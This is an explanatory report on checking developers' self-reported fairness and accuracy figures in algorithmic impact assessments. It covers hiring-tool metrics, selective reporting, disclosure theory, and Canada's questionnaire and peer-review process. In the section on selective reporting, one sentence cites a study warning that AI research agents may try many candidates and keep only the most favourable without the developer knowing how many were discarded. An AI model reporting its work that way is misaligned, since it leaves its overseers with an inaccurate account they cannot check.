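# Independent verification of developers' own evaluations in mandatory algorithmic impact assessments

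## What an algorithmic impact assessment is and who produces its evidence

An algorithmic impact assessment is a document that sets out how an automated system is likely to affect people and what the organisations responsible for it have done to prevent harm. Several governments require one, by law or by binding policy, before an organisation uses software to make or support decisions about people, such as whom to interview for a job or whose benefit claim to investigate. The developer, which may be a company or a public body, builds the system, and the deployer uses it. One organisation can be both.

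Most of an assessment is descriptive, but some of it reports measurements, such as how often the system errs or how often it selects women compared with men. These numbers usually come from a developer-run evaluation, a test whose design, data and execution the developer controls. A figure the developer reports from such a test is a self-reported result. Whether anyone else checks it depends on the legal regime, and some regimes do not specify.

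### Origins in environmental and privacy law

The case for algorithmic impact assessments began with a lack of information about the automated systems that public agencies used. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), a proposal from the AI Now Institute in New York, described American agencies that used such systems in criminal justice, policing and schools, though few had to disclose them. Residents had to rely on journalists, researchers and public records requests. Many agencies also struggled to work out whether their own systems treated groups differently. In New Orleans, the data company Palantir gave the police its analytics platform for free, which made the arrangement less visible to the city council. The mayor's office let the contract lapse after reporters uncovered it.

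The proposal looked to environmental law for a remedy. Since 1970, the US National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before committing to them. This approach appeals to legislators because they don't need to master the science. *Assembling Accountability, from the Ground Up* (Moss, Singh and colleagues, 2021) explains that Congress did not have to understand coal ash or soil lead. It only had to create a duty to assess, so that toxicologists and biologists could bring their knowledge into the decision. How well this worked is disputed. Reisman and colleagues credit environmental statements with making agencies more sensitive to environmental values, though not with ending environmental damage. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2021) cites research from the 1980s which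 found that the process helped development projects go ahead, despite its aim of balancing competing interests.

Privacy law supplied a second, more modest model. Under the E-Government Act of 2002, US federal agencies themselves assess the privacy effects of new systems that handle personal data. *Assembling Accountability*, Data & Society's study of impact assessment in five fields, describes a facial recognition program planned in 2013 by an agency that issues travel documents. The agency's own chief information coordinator carried out the assessment. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a similar instrument, the data protection impact assessment. Reisman and colleagues criticised it because organisations do not share it with the public and it has no built-in review by outside researchers.

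Their own design therefore added outside checks to the self-assessment. Agencies would publish it, take public comments, face challenges if it was deficient, and give outside researchers access to the system once it was in use. Suppliers would at minimum waive trade secrecy over information about testing, validation and performance. Canada made assessment compulsory a year later. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in effect since April 2019, requires federal departments to complete an assessment and release its results before a system goes into production. Data & Society judged that government schemes of this kind most resemble fiscal and privacy assessments, although advocates prefer to trace them to environmental ones.

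### Assessment, evaluation, audit and verification

Laws and policy papers use several terms for overlapping activities. Watkins and colleagues call "algorithmic impact assessment" an umbrella term for a range of processes and documents. "Audit" is also ambiguous. According to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a legal provision that calls for an audit may mean either a self-assessment or a rigorous review by an independent body with access to the data.

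A hypothetical CV-screening tool shows how the activities differ. The tool reads each application and either advances it to a recruiter or rejects it. In the developer's test, it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women.

An *evaluation* is a test that measures how a system performs, such as running the tool on those 200 CVs and counting the results. The *impact assessment* is the later document that includes these counts and describes who will apply, what could go wrong and what the employer will do about it. An *audit* is a structured examination against stated criteria that ends in a reported finding. For example, an auditor might compare the counts with a legal threshold and report that the tool meets it. *Verification* means checking whether a particular reported claim is true, such as the claim that the tool advanced 40 of the 100 women.

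An audit does not always include verification of the developer's evidence, although the two are easily confused. An auditor of a hiring tool can accept the developer's counts, calculate the ratios correctly and issue a clean finding without ever seeing a CV. The finding also depends on the audit's criteria, which Data & Society notes can come from a regulation, an industry standard or a technical description that the developer wrote. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), guidance from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), includes verification among the tasks of an audit, so the auditor should ask whether the system's processes, controls and performance are "as claimed". An audit may well omit this step where the law does not require it.

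Assessments also differ from audits in timing. They normally come before a decision, which they are meant to inform, whereas outside audits examine a system that already exists. Before deployment there are no results from the deployer's own applicants, so the developer's figures may be the only ones available unless the deployer runs a trial or commissions a test.

People who examine a system also differ in their relationship to its developer. A first-party examiner works inside the developer's organisation. A second-party examiner is an outsider under contract to the developer, often with access to the system's internal workings. A third-party examiner has no formal relationship with the developer and, by Data & Society's definition, sees only the system's outputs. These labels are a rough guide to independence, which also depends on who pays and who controls publication.

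### The measures an assessment reports

A *selection rate* is the share of a group that a system selects. The CV tool's selection rate is 50/100 = 0.5 for men and 40/100 = 0.4 for women. A group's *impact ratio* is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so for women it is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

In American employment practice, the *four-fifths rule* treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, meaning that a selection procedure disadvantages a group. The CV tool's ratio is exactly 0.8, so it does not fall below the threshold. If one of the 200 CVs had been decided differently, so that the tool advanced 39 women, the ratio would have been 0.78. That difference can be expensive for an employer. As Mondaq explains, the federal guidelines behind the rule require an employer whose procedure has adverse impact to carry out a formal study showing that the procedure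 is related to the job.

Those guidelines, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, date from 1978 and are now losing federal support. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal ban on employment discrimination. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that the federal personnel office removed references to them from its hiring regulations from July 31. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, has moved to rescind the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the commission's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and the rescission would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines*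 (2026) points out that employers would still face liability for practices that look neutral but fall harder on one group. The ratio remains a convenient way to describe a gap, regardless of how much legal weight the 0.8 threshold keeps.

The ratio doesn't show whether the tool advanced the right people. To check that, somebody has to decide which applicants were qualified. Suppose experienced recruiters read all 200 CVs and judged 40 of the men and 40 of the women to be qualified, and that the tool's choices compared with theirs as follows.

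| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Qualified, and advanced by the tool | 32 | 24 | 56 |
| Qualified, but rejected by the tool | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Unqualified, but advanced by the tool | 18 | 16 | 34 |
| Unqualified, and rejected by the tool | 42 | 44 | 86 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of the cases a system should flag that it actually flags. Here the tool advanced 56 of 80 qualified applicants, a sensitivity of 0.7. The *false positive rate* is the share of the cases a system should not flag that it flags anyway. The tool advanced 34 of 120 unqualified applicants, a false positive rate of about 0.28. For a medical alarm, sensitivity is the share of sick patients it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of healthy patients it flags.

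The tool's sensitivity is 0.8 for men and 0.6 for women, so it rejects qualified women at twice the rate of qualified men. This disparity is worse than the impact ratio of 0.8 suggested. A developer could report that ratio honestly, and the assessment would still not show the problem.

Many systems produce a score first and then apply a cut-off. If the employer lowers the cut-off, more qualified and more unqualified applicants get through, so sensitivity and the false positive rate both rise. Plotting one against the other for every possible cut-off gives a curve, which the *AUC*, or area under the curve, summarises in one number. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen qualified applicant scores higher than a randomly chosen unqualified one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 means perfect ranking. The 80 qualified and 120 unqualified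 applicants form 9,600 such pairs, so an AUC of 0.75 would mean that the tool ranks 7,200 of them correctly. Because the AUC covers all cut-offs, a tool can have a respectable AUC and still perform poorly at the one the employer uses.

### How a figure travels from the test to the regulator

Suppose a government department wants to buy the CV tool and must first complete an assessment. The impact ratio of 0.8 already exists by then. The developer chose the 200 CVs, set the cut-off, ran the tool and decided which measures to report. Moss and colleagues argue that some self-assessment is unavoidable, and that the worst case is when companies "get to choose the metrics".

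The department then fills in the form. It supplies some of the evidence itself, because it knows more than the developer about what the job involves, who tends to apply, and whether a recruiter will look at rejected CVs. It has little evidence of its own about the tool's performance. Data & Society describes the procuring agency as "relying heavily on the vendor" for information about how the system works. So a member of staff copies the 0.8 from the supplier's documentation into the form, and the figure appears under the department's name although nobody there has measured it.

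Next, a senior official signs the assessment. In Canada, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat gives responsibility for completing and releasing it to the assistant deputy minister in charge of the program, or to another senior official whom the department head names. The law firm Osler notes that the duty to comply falls on the department using the system. The signature establishes who must answer for the decision, but it adds no evidence about the tool. The official must answer for a figure that someone else produced, and may have no right to see the CVs behind it unless the purchase contract grants one.

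What happens next varies. A Canadian department publishes the results, and scrutiny then depends on whether a journalist, a rejected applicant or a court takes an interest. Under the GDPR, as Reisman and colleagues describe it, an organisation has to consult the data protection authority only if it finds its system to be "high risk", so its own judgment partly determines whether a regulator sees the assessment. A bill introduced in the US Congress in 2019 would have let companies choose whether to publish. Even a regulator who reads the form closely is relying on the developer's number. The regulator might notice an arithmetical error, but could not tell from the form that the developer had tested the system on three sets of CVs and reported only the most favourable result.

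There is still a serious argument for leaving the testing with developers, who have the best access to the relevant material. NTIA found in 2024 that internal evaluation was more mature than independent evaluation, and the software industry group BSA told the agency that compulsory publication of internal assessments would make firms examine themselves less thoroughly. BSA's argument is plausible for a review that a company conducts to find its own mistakes, but weaker for a figure that a public official will rely on when deciding whose application a recruiter reads. NTIA itself concluded that self-assessments were unlikely to be sufficient, partly because organisations may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would.

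## What a developer-run evaluation can and cannot establish

An official who finds an impact ratio of 0.8 on an assessment form wants to know whether the department can use the tool. The ratio measures only how one version of the tool treated one set of CVs on one occasion. To conclude from the developer's reported result that the system is acceptable in use, the official has to accept six premises.

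1. The developer computed the figure correctly.
2. The test data resemble the people whom the system will affect.
3. The version that the developer tested is the version that the deployer uses.
4. The metric captures the harm.
5. The developer left out no unfavourable results.
6. The deployer uses the system in the way the developer tested it.

The argument needs all six to hold. If each had an independent 90% chance of holding, all six would hold only about 53% of the time. They aren't independent, because a careless developer probably gets several wrong at once, but a form full of plausible statements can still be a weak basis for a decision.

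### How each premise can fail without a lie

Calculation errors often come from decisions about whom to count. Suppose the CV tool cannot open 20 of the 100 women's files, and the developer's script skips those files. The tool advanced 40 women, so the script divides 40 by 80, gets 50%, the same rate as for men, and reports an impact ratio of 1. But the women whose files would not open get no interview either, so they should be counted, which makes the ratio 0.8. Rerunning the script would reveal the error if the developer shares the script. Sharing is uncommon even in published AI research. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of the literature on standard AI tests, cites a survey in which only four such tests came with scripts to replicate their results.

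A figure can also be correct but too imprecise to use. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, compare two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women. One had 100 applicants of each sex and the other had ten. Both have a ratio of 0.67, but if the small firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would have hired women at a higher rate than men. With the CV tool's 200 applicants, a standard 95% confidence interval around its ratio of 0.8 runs from about 0.59 to 1.09, so the test is compatible with anything from a severe disadvantage for women to a slight advantage.

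The people in the test data may differ from the people the system is later used on. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, trained several kinds of model on mortgage data from one part of Boston, using software meant to equalise approval rates for men and women, and then tested them on another part of the city. For one kind of model, the gap between the sexes grew from 8.69 to 30.63 percentage points. Its accuracy rose from about 82% to 92%, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the wider gap. Test data can also be too similar to the training data. In 2023, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, two researchers found that OpenAI's GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from a coding competition site as long as the site had added them before 5 September 2021. The older problems were probably in the model's training data.

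Software keeps changing after it is tested. A supplier retrains the CV tool every few months, but the old score stays in the assessment because nobody has a reason to reopen it. A similar problem arose publicly on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the version ranked on the site was not guaranteed to be the version customers could use. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a less innocent case. It quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the team behind the company's Llama 4 models used different models for different benchmarks. Each score could be genuine even though no single model had achieved them all.

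Choosing the metric is harder, because reasonable people disagree about what the harm is. COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, became the standard example in 2016. The news organisation ProPublica found that among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have received a medium or high score. The developer, Northpointe, answered that at any given score, Black and white defendants were about equally likely to reoffend. Meding and Hagendorff (2023) explain in *Fairness Hacking*, without accusing either side of bad faith, that a tool cannot satisfy both standards when the groups' overall reoffending rates differ. A developer can therefore tell the truth while reporting only the standard its tool meets, and readers of the assessment may never learn that another exists.

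The four-fifths rule was never a legal test, as Raghavan and Kim show, though developers often treat it as one. American courts have found discriminatory effect at ratios above 0.8 and declined to find it at ratios below, particularly in small samples. They usually ask whether the gap could have arisen by chance. This approach has a weakness when the developer runs the test. Meding and Hagendorff note that researchers normally hope for a statistically significant result, whereas a developer checking for discrimination may hope for a non-significant one. A small test set makes that result more likely, since a real gap is harder to tell from chance when there are few applicants.

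Developers who leave out bad results rarely feel that they are concealing anything. A team tests an early version, dislikes the gap between groups, changes something, tests again, and reports only the last run. It makes many of the choices involved without noticing them. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, used US census data to predict who has public health insurance, and showed that decisions about the evaluation alone could give the same model very different scores on the same fairness metric. A developer can therefore improve a result without switching metrics, by making each small decision about the test in the way that favors the model.

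Finally, the deployer may use the system differently from how the developer tested it. Suppose an employer has far more applicants than the developer expected and raises the CV tool's cut-off, so that it advances 10% of men instead of 50%. If the scores of men and women follow bell curves of equal width, the tool now advances about 6% of women, and the impact ratio falls from 0.8 to about 0.62 even though the software hasn't changed. Simson and colleagues list later changes to cut-offs among the decisions that developers may not think of as decisions.

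A system's purpose can also shift. In San José, California, the city mounted cameras on a vehicle to test software that detected potholes and illegal dumping, but also tents and vehicles that people were living in. *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) reports that residents asked whether the city would use the detections to penalise people or to connect them with housing. The software's accuracy would be the same in either case, so no accuracy figure could have answered them. The city narrowed the pilot to road safety only after a newspaper put the story on its front page.

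### What selective reporting does to a figure

The effect of leaving out results is easy to calculate. Suppose a hiring tool's true selection rates are 50% for men and 37.5% for women. Its true impact ratio is then 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold. Suppose also that each test of the tool has a standard error of 0.05, which means its result typically differs from the true ratio by about that much. A test that precise requires about 600 applicants of each sex, which is a reasonably large sample.

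The developer runs the tool on eight independent test sets and reports the best result. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of eight results is on average 1.42 standard errors above the truth, so the expected reported figure is 0.75 + 1.42 × 0.05, or about 0.82. That figure passes the rule even though the tool fails it and all eight tests were sound.

| Test sets tried | Expected best ratio | Chance that the best is 0.8 or higher |
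|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.78 | 29% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 50% |
| 8 | 0.82 | 75% |
| 16 | 0.84 | 94% |

The distortion is larger in smaller tests. With 100 applicants of each sex, the standard error is about 0.12, and the best of eight would be roughly 0.92.

The problem is that the developer did not report the other seven tests. If it had published all eight results, their average would have had a standard error of only 0.018 and would have placed the tool below 0.8 with little doubt. Even disclosing only the number of tests would help, because readers need that number to apply the simplest statistical remedy, the Bonferroni correction. Meding and Hagendorff describe this correction, which divides the threshold for significance by the number of tests.

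Real systems behave much like the calculation. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to Chatbot Arena under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two candidate versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The site allowed some companies to test privately and publish only the version they preferred, and Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same ranking, and the experiment with identical copies was very small. The 17-point gap is also within the margins of error, which were around 20 points for each copy. This supports their argument, since a company that publishes the higher of two such scores may be reporting a difference due to chance.

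The Boston mortgage data show the same thing for a fairness measure. Black and colleagues randomly divided the data into training and test portions ten times and trained new models on each division. One kind of model had an average gap between men and women of 20.08 percentage points, the worst of the four kinds tested. On its best division, the gap was 6.74 points and it looked like the fairest of the four, so a developer who ran only that division would have chosen the wrong model in good faith. Some of the spread across divisions reflects real differences between the retrained models rather than chance.

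The assumption of eight attempts may now be too low. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), a study of AI systems that carry out research, warns that these systems can quickly try many candidates and keep the most favourable. A developer who delegates testing to such a system might not know how many results it discarded.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared how capable AI models appear on benchmarks whose results leading developers publish and on benchmarks whose results they don't. If developers tuned their models to the published benchmarks or reported results selectively, the models should look more capable on those, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is reassuring about large companies' general-purpose models, whose scores on public benchmarks outsiders can often check. It is less reassuring about a hiring tool that its developer tested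 on private CVs, where outsiders could not repeat the test.

### How far a pass should raise confidence

Whether a good result is worth much depends on how often bad tools get one too. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Assume that 70% of the tools on the market are acceptable and that 95% of acceptable tools pass the developer's test. Assume also that the test is fairly strict, so that only 20% of unacceptable tools pass. The probability that a tool which passed is acceptable is then

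(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20) = 0.665 / 0.725 ≈ 0.92.

The pass has raised the official's confidence from 70% to about 92%. If the developer can choose the test sets, the metric and the run to report, so that 80% of unacceptable tools pass, the second term in the denominator grows from 0.06 to 0.24. The official's confidence after a pass is then 0.665 / 0.905, or about 73%, which is barely above the original 70%.

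An 80% pass rate for bad tools is plausible, since the tool with a true ratio of 0.75 had a 75% chance of passing the best of eight tests, compared with 16% for a single test. Because the two situations look identical on paper, an official who thinks them equally likely should arrive at about 82%, and can improve on that estimate only by learning how the developer got its figure. The starting value of 70% is also an assumption, and nobody has measured it for hiring tools.

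### What the developer's result does establish

Unfavourable results deserve more trust than favourable ones. A developer who reports an impact ratio of 0.70 had an incentive to report a higher one, and if 0.70 was the best of several results, the others were lower. Lawyers call such a statement an admission against interest. It is probably the most informative thing an assessment can contain, and an official should accept it even from a developer whose favourable results deserve doubt.

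Unless it was invented, a specific figure also shows that some testing took place, which matters because testing can be difficult. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale* (Ashar, Ginena and colleagues, 2024), an analysis of 107 internal assessments at a large audio-streaming company, reports that teams there struggled to find suitable metrics, baselines for comparison, thresholds for action, and the data to run the tests at all. A developer who can state selection rates for men and women has at least found out who the applicants were and counted them.

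The developer's figure is a dated claim that others can check later, and a court or regulator can punish the developer if it is false. Such a claim is more useful when it is specific. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, contrasts a diamond's weight, which a buyer can easily check, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to check. "The tool is fair" is also too vague, but "In March 2026, version 2.1 advanced 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men" can be tested years later if the developer keeps the CVs and that version of the software.

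Deterrence also requires a realistic chance that someone will check the developer's figures. If a false figure wins a contract worth $200,000 and one false figure in twenty is discovered, the penalty has to exceed $4 million to make lying unprofitable. A penalty for false statements doesn't apply to a developer that reports only the best of eight results, because the reported result is true. For the law to cover selective reporting, the form would have to require developers to declare how many tests they ran.

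### The case for leaving the testing to developers

The strongest argument for self-assessment is that developers know their own systems. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that developers should have the duty to look for a fairer version of a model that disadvantages some group, because they already test alternatives constantly as they build it. People who bring discrimination claims may lack the money, technical skill and data to search themselves. The streaming company's experience supports this argument up to a point. Ashar and colleagues found that a reader needed detailed knowledge of a product even to understand some of the teams' answers. The process also led to better search and recommendations, additional safety mechanisms and less use of personal data.

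Insiders don't always know their systems well, though. Some teams at the same company had inherited old software after reorganisations and had little working knowledge of it. Others depended on other teams' systems and could not see the whole path from data to user. An outsider would have faced the same gaps in knowledge, probably with less help.

Cost also favors having developers run evaluations. The developer already has the data, computers and staff, so another test is cheap, while an outsider would have to assemble them first. One law firm told NTIA that combining AI assessments with a company's existing accountability structures should probably be the default. Internal testing can also catch a fault before it harms any applicant, while it is still cheap to fix.

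Developers who may have to pay for harm have a reason to look for it without prompting, at least when the harm is visible and traceable, as when a machine injures its operator. Harm from hiring software is harder to detect, because rejected applicants seldom know that software rejected them and cannot see how it treated everyone else. Liability can also discourage or distort testing. Raghavan and Kim recall that employers had a strong incentive to avoid a finding of adverse impact, because the formal study that follows is complex and costly. A developer selling to such employers has the same incentive to report a selection-rate ratio of at least 0.8, the usual threshold for avoiding that finding.

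These are good reasons to have developers test their systems, and to have them do it early, but not to rely on the results without checking them. IEEE, the engineers' standards body, told NTIA that self-certification of software is "a clear conflict of interest".

### Whether buyers read silence as bad news

Economics offers a more ambitious defence of self-reporting, which implies that selective reporting should be self-defeating. Grossman imagines a seller of boxes that each hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may be vague about it but may not lie. If the seller labels a box as holding at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed seven. If the box has no label, the buyer concludes that it is empty. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague and states the true number.

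The same argument applies to CV tools. Suppose the true impact ratios of competing tools run from 0.6 to 1. The supplier at 1 publishes its ratio. Buyers then expect less of the suppliers who stay silent, which gives the supplier at 0.95 a reason to publish, then the one at 0.9, and so on. Eventually only the worst supplier is silent, and buyers infer that its ratio is the lowest. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and can show or hide each one. The buyer's best policy is extreme scepticism, and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Grossman concluded that governments don't need to compel disclosure where it costs nothing.

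The conclusion depends on conditions that impact assessments mostly fail to meet. The first is that buyers can easily check a claim afterwards, as they could by counting the apples in a box. An employer can work out the impact ratio among its own applicants once the tool is running, but it cannot recompute the developer's test without the developer's CVs. Even specialist evaluators have trouble getting that kind of material. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that developers of the most advanced AI models control the terms of outside evaluation, and that some have restricted evaluators' access to model details and set very short deadlines.

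The theorem also requires that disclosure have no drawbacks, since otherwise the seller has an innocent reason for silence. Test data may contain personal information or trade secrets, and in some fields publication is dangerous. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared how AI developers report tests for chemical and biological risks. The reports varied considerably, and concern about revealing security-relevant information might explain some of the omissions. Grossman said that the theorem fails when disclosure is costly, and told readers to view his policy conclusion "with extreme caution".

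The buyer must also know that the seller has the information. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* analyzes a case in which the seller's test is occasionally inconclusive. A seller with a bad result can then stay silent and pass for one whose test was inconclusive, so the buyer thinks somewhat better of the product than it deserves. This condition is far from met for hiring tools. Many developers have no data on applicants' disabilities, for example, so a developer that does have a result can believably say it has none.

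The most damaging gap is that an official usually cannot tell whether the developer has reported every result. Milgrom's basic model assumes that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom also examined the case where the buyer can absorb only k of N results, and the seller reports the k most favourable. An assessment form with a single box for the impact ratio sets k at one. Milgrom's buyer is not misled, because that buyer knows N and assumes that the unreported results are no better than the worst reported one. An official who knew that 0.82 was the best of eight results could work back to 0.75 in the same way, but on most forms the official cannot see whether N was one or eight.

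Even with all of this in place, the theory holds only if readers are suspicious enough of silence, and experiments suggest that many are not. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) gave some participants private information and let them decide whether to reveal it to others. These participants disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many of the receivers were not sceptical enough about the silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. A department that buys a hiring tool every few years gets almost no such feedback, since it never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed. It also has less at stake than the buyer of an empty apple box, because a bad tool mainly harms those applicants.

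A compulsory assessment partly fixes this. Grossman accepted that a disclosure law may help when a buyer "literally has no idea of what to ask", and a form with set questions supplies what to ask. The developer also can't stay completely silent, though it can still choose which true figure to enter. For qualities that are too costly to verify, Grossman proposed a warranty tied to an event that both sides can observe. A department could write one into the purchase contract, so that the supplier pays if the impact ratio among the department's own applicants falls below 0.8 in the first year. A supplier who had seen seven worse results would then have to allow for them in its price.

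## Questionnaires and written risk assessments in Canada and the United States

A form with fixed questions limits what a developer can leave out, if the questions cover the right things and someone reads the answers critically. Canada's federal government has used such a form since 2019. In the United States, lawmakers and agencies have preferred written assessments on a list of topics. Colorado dropped its requirement in 2026, before any company had to complete an assessment.

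### How Canada's questionnaire produces an impact level

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* contains 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigating it. A federal department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and publishes the second version. The risk questions are worth up to 169 points, with 55 for questions about data, 52 for questions about effects on people and the environment, and only 15 for the nine questions about the algorithm itself.

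The risk points add up to the raw impact score. The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points, and a department that earns at least 80% of them (62 points) deducts 15% from its raw score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level, which determines the safeguards that the federal directive requires.

| Level | Score | Peer review before launch | Who may decide | Who approves the system |
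|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, little to no impact | 0–25% | None | The system alone | No special approval |
| 2, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system alone | No special approval |
| 3, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person makes the final decision | The head of the department |
| 4, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts, who write separate reports | A person makes the final decision | The Treasury Board |

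The deduction can remove the need for outside review. A project with a raw score of 48 has 28% of the points and belongs at level 2. If the department also claims 62 mitigation points, based on answers that no outsider has checked, the score falls to 40.8, or 24%, and the project drops to level 1, which requires no expert review.

A department's lack of knowledge about a system can also lower the score. The Secretariat instructs departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for risk questions it can understate the risk. For example, a department that doesn't know whether its supplier's tool combines data from several sources avoids the points that a "yes" would add.

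Most of the questions are about a department's procedures rather than their results. A department earns points for having a documented process to test its data for bias, whatever the tests found. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, found that only nine of the 65 risk questions call for a long written explanation. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticises the Canadian format for focusing on a system's effects and leaving out the details of design and training that might explain them. An outsider would need those details to check a department's claims.

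### A reported accuracy of 90%

Some departments report performance figures. Employment and Social Development Canada runs Canada's employment insurance, and its officers recalculate a claim when new information arrives. About 300,000 recalculations a year had accumulated since 2013, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. The department trained a model to predict whether a recalculation would raise a claimant's benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that it could close the cases predicted to be unchanged and give officers the rest.

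In *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, Employment and Social Development Canada rated the effect on claimants' economic interests as "little to no impact", reasoning that the model "accurately identifies" unchanged claims "at a rate of 90%". This could mean that the model recognised 90% of the claims that needed no change (its sensitivity), or that 90% of the claims it marked as unchanged really needed no change. The second figure would help readers estimate how many people might lose money. If the department closed 40,000 claims as unchanged and 90% of those were correct, the other 4,000 should have changed, and some of those claimants were owed more. If the 90% is the model's sensitivity, readers can't work out this number from the form.

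The scale is realistic, since Employment and Social Development Canada's *Reducing Employment Insurance Backlog* reports that the model helped complete more than 40,000 claims in July 2023. The department said the worst case would be the model marking a claim as unchanged when the claimant is entitled to a higher benefit, but it gave no rate for that error.

Elsewhere on the form, the department gave the same paragraph about reducing the backlog as its answer to six different questions, including why the effects on people's rights and privacy would be small. It had documented its bias testing but had not published the documents, and it had consulted nobody outside the federal government. It had not done a Gender-based Analysis Plus, Canada's standard method for examining how a policy affects different groups.

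The project scored 30 points, which put it at level 1, so the 90% figure needed no peer review. As internal safeguards, staff spot-checked randomly chosen claims that the model predicted would stay the same, and an officer would recalculate a claim if the claimant asked about it. The department could supply the missing error rate by publishing the results of those spot checks.

### What a Canadian peer reviewer checks

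From level 2 up, the department must commission a peer review and publish the findings. It chooses the reviewer, who can come from another public body, a university, a civil society organisation or a private firm. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* recommends someone from outside the department and lists payment for the review as a possible conflict of interest. Payment is still allowed if it is fair and documented. The department also judges whether it has dealt adequately with any conflict.

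The reviewer first compares the questionnaire with the supporting documents and confirms the impact level. If an answer needs correcting, the review stops until the department has dealt with it. The reviewer then examines areas such as data quality, fairness, privacy and security, "without necessarily replicating the outputs", so rerunning the developer's tests is optional.

The guide suggests that departments supply performance figures, evidence of bias testing and information about "other models considered or tested". The last item is useful because it gives a reviewer grounds to ask whether the reported model was the best of several attempts. The guide recommends access to the model itself only "where possible".

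A reviewer who finds serious faults cannot stop a system's launch. The report goes to the assistant deputy minister in charge of the program, with the department's response. The department can publish a plain-language summary, written in consultation with the reviewer, instead of the full report if it gives reasons such as security or intellectual property. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023), the department must publish the review findings, like the assessment, before the system starts operating.

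### One assessment and its review

International Experience Canada lets young people from partner countries work in Canada. The immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), built a tool that sorts the program's work permit applications. The tool applies written criteria, without machine learning, and automatically finds routine applicants eligible, but it can't refuse anyone. An officer then checks whether the applicant is admissible to Canada and makes the final decision. IRCC's *Automation to speed up processing of International Experience Canada work permits* reports that the algorithmic impact assessment rated the tool's impact as moderate, so the department needed a peer review.

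The data science team at Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, carried out the peer review. According to the *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*, published by Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the team worked from documents that IRCC supplied, including the completed questionnaire, an analysis of effects on different groups, a plan for quality checks after launch, and descriptions of the tool's purpose and rules. The reviewers concluded that the tool was "highly accurate and interpretable" and had no significant concerns about its use.

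The published summary gives stronger evidence that the tool's rules are understandable than that its results are accurate. Reviewers can read the written rules to judge whether they are understandable, and can compare them with the immigration regulations. Testing accuracy requires comparing the tool's results with correct decisions on real applications, and the summary contains neither an error rate nor a description of such a test. Reviewers who only read the rules would also miss a programming mistake, such as code that treats a missing date as a valid one.

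The reviewers found that an officer who knew the tool had approved an applicant's eligibility might examine the rest of the file less strictly. They recommended that IRCC explain how it would train officers to avoid this and name who would monitor the tool.

IRCC replied that staff would fully reassess a random sample of applications twice a week. Analysts would produce statistics weekly, or less often after three months if the results were good. The user manual would leave out the tool's rules so that officers would not rely on them. The random sample comes closest to an independent test of accuracy, especially if the staff who reassess the files don't know the tool's answers. But IRCC runs this test itself, and the test began only once applicants were already subject to the tool, which launched on 7 November 2023.

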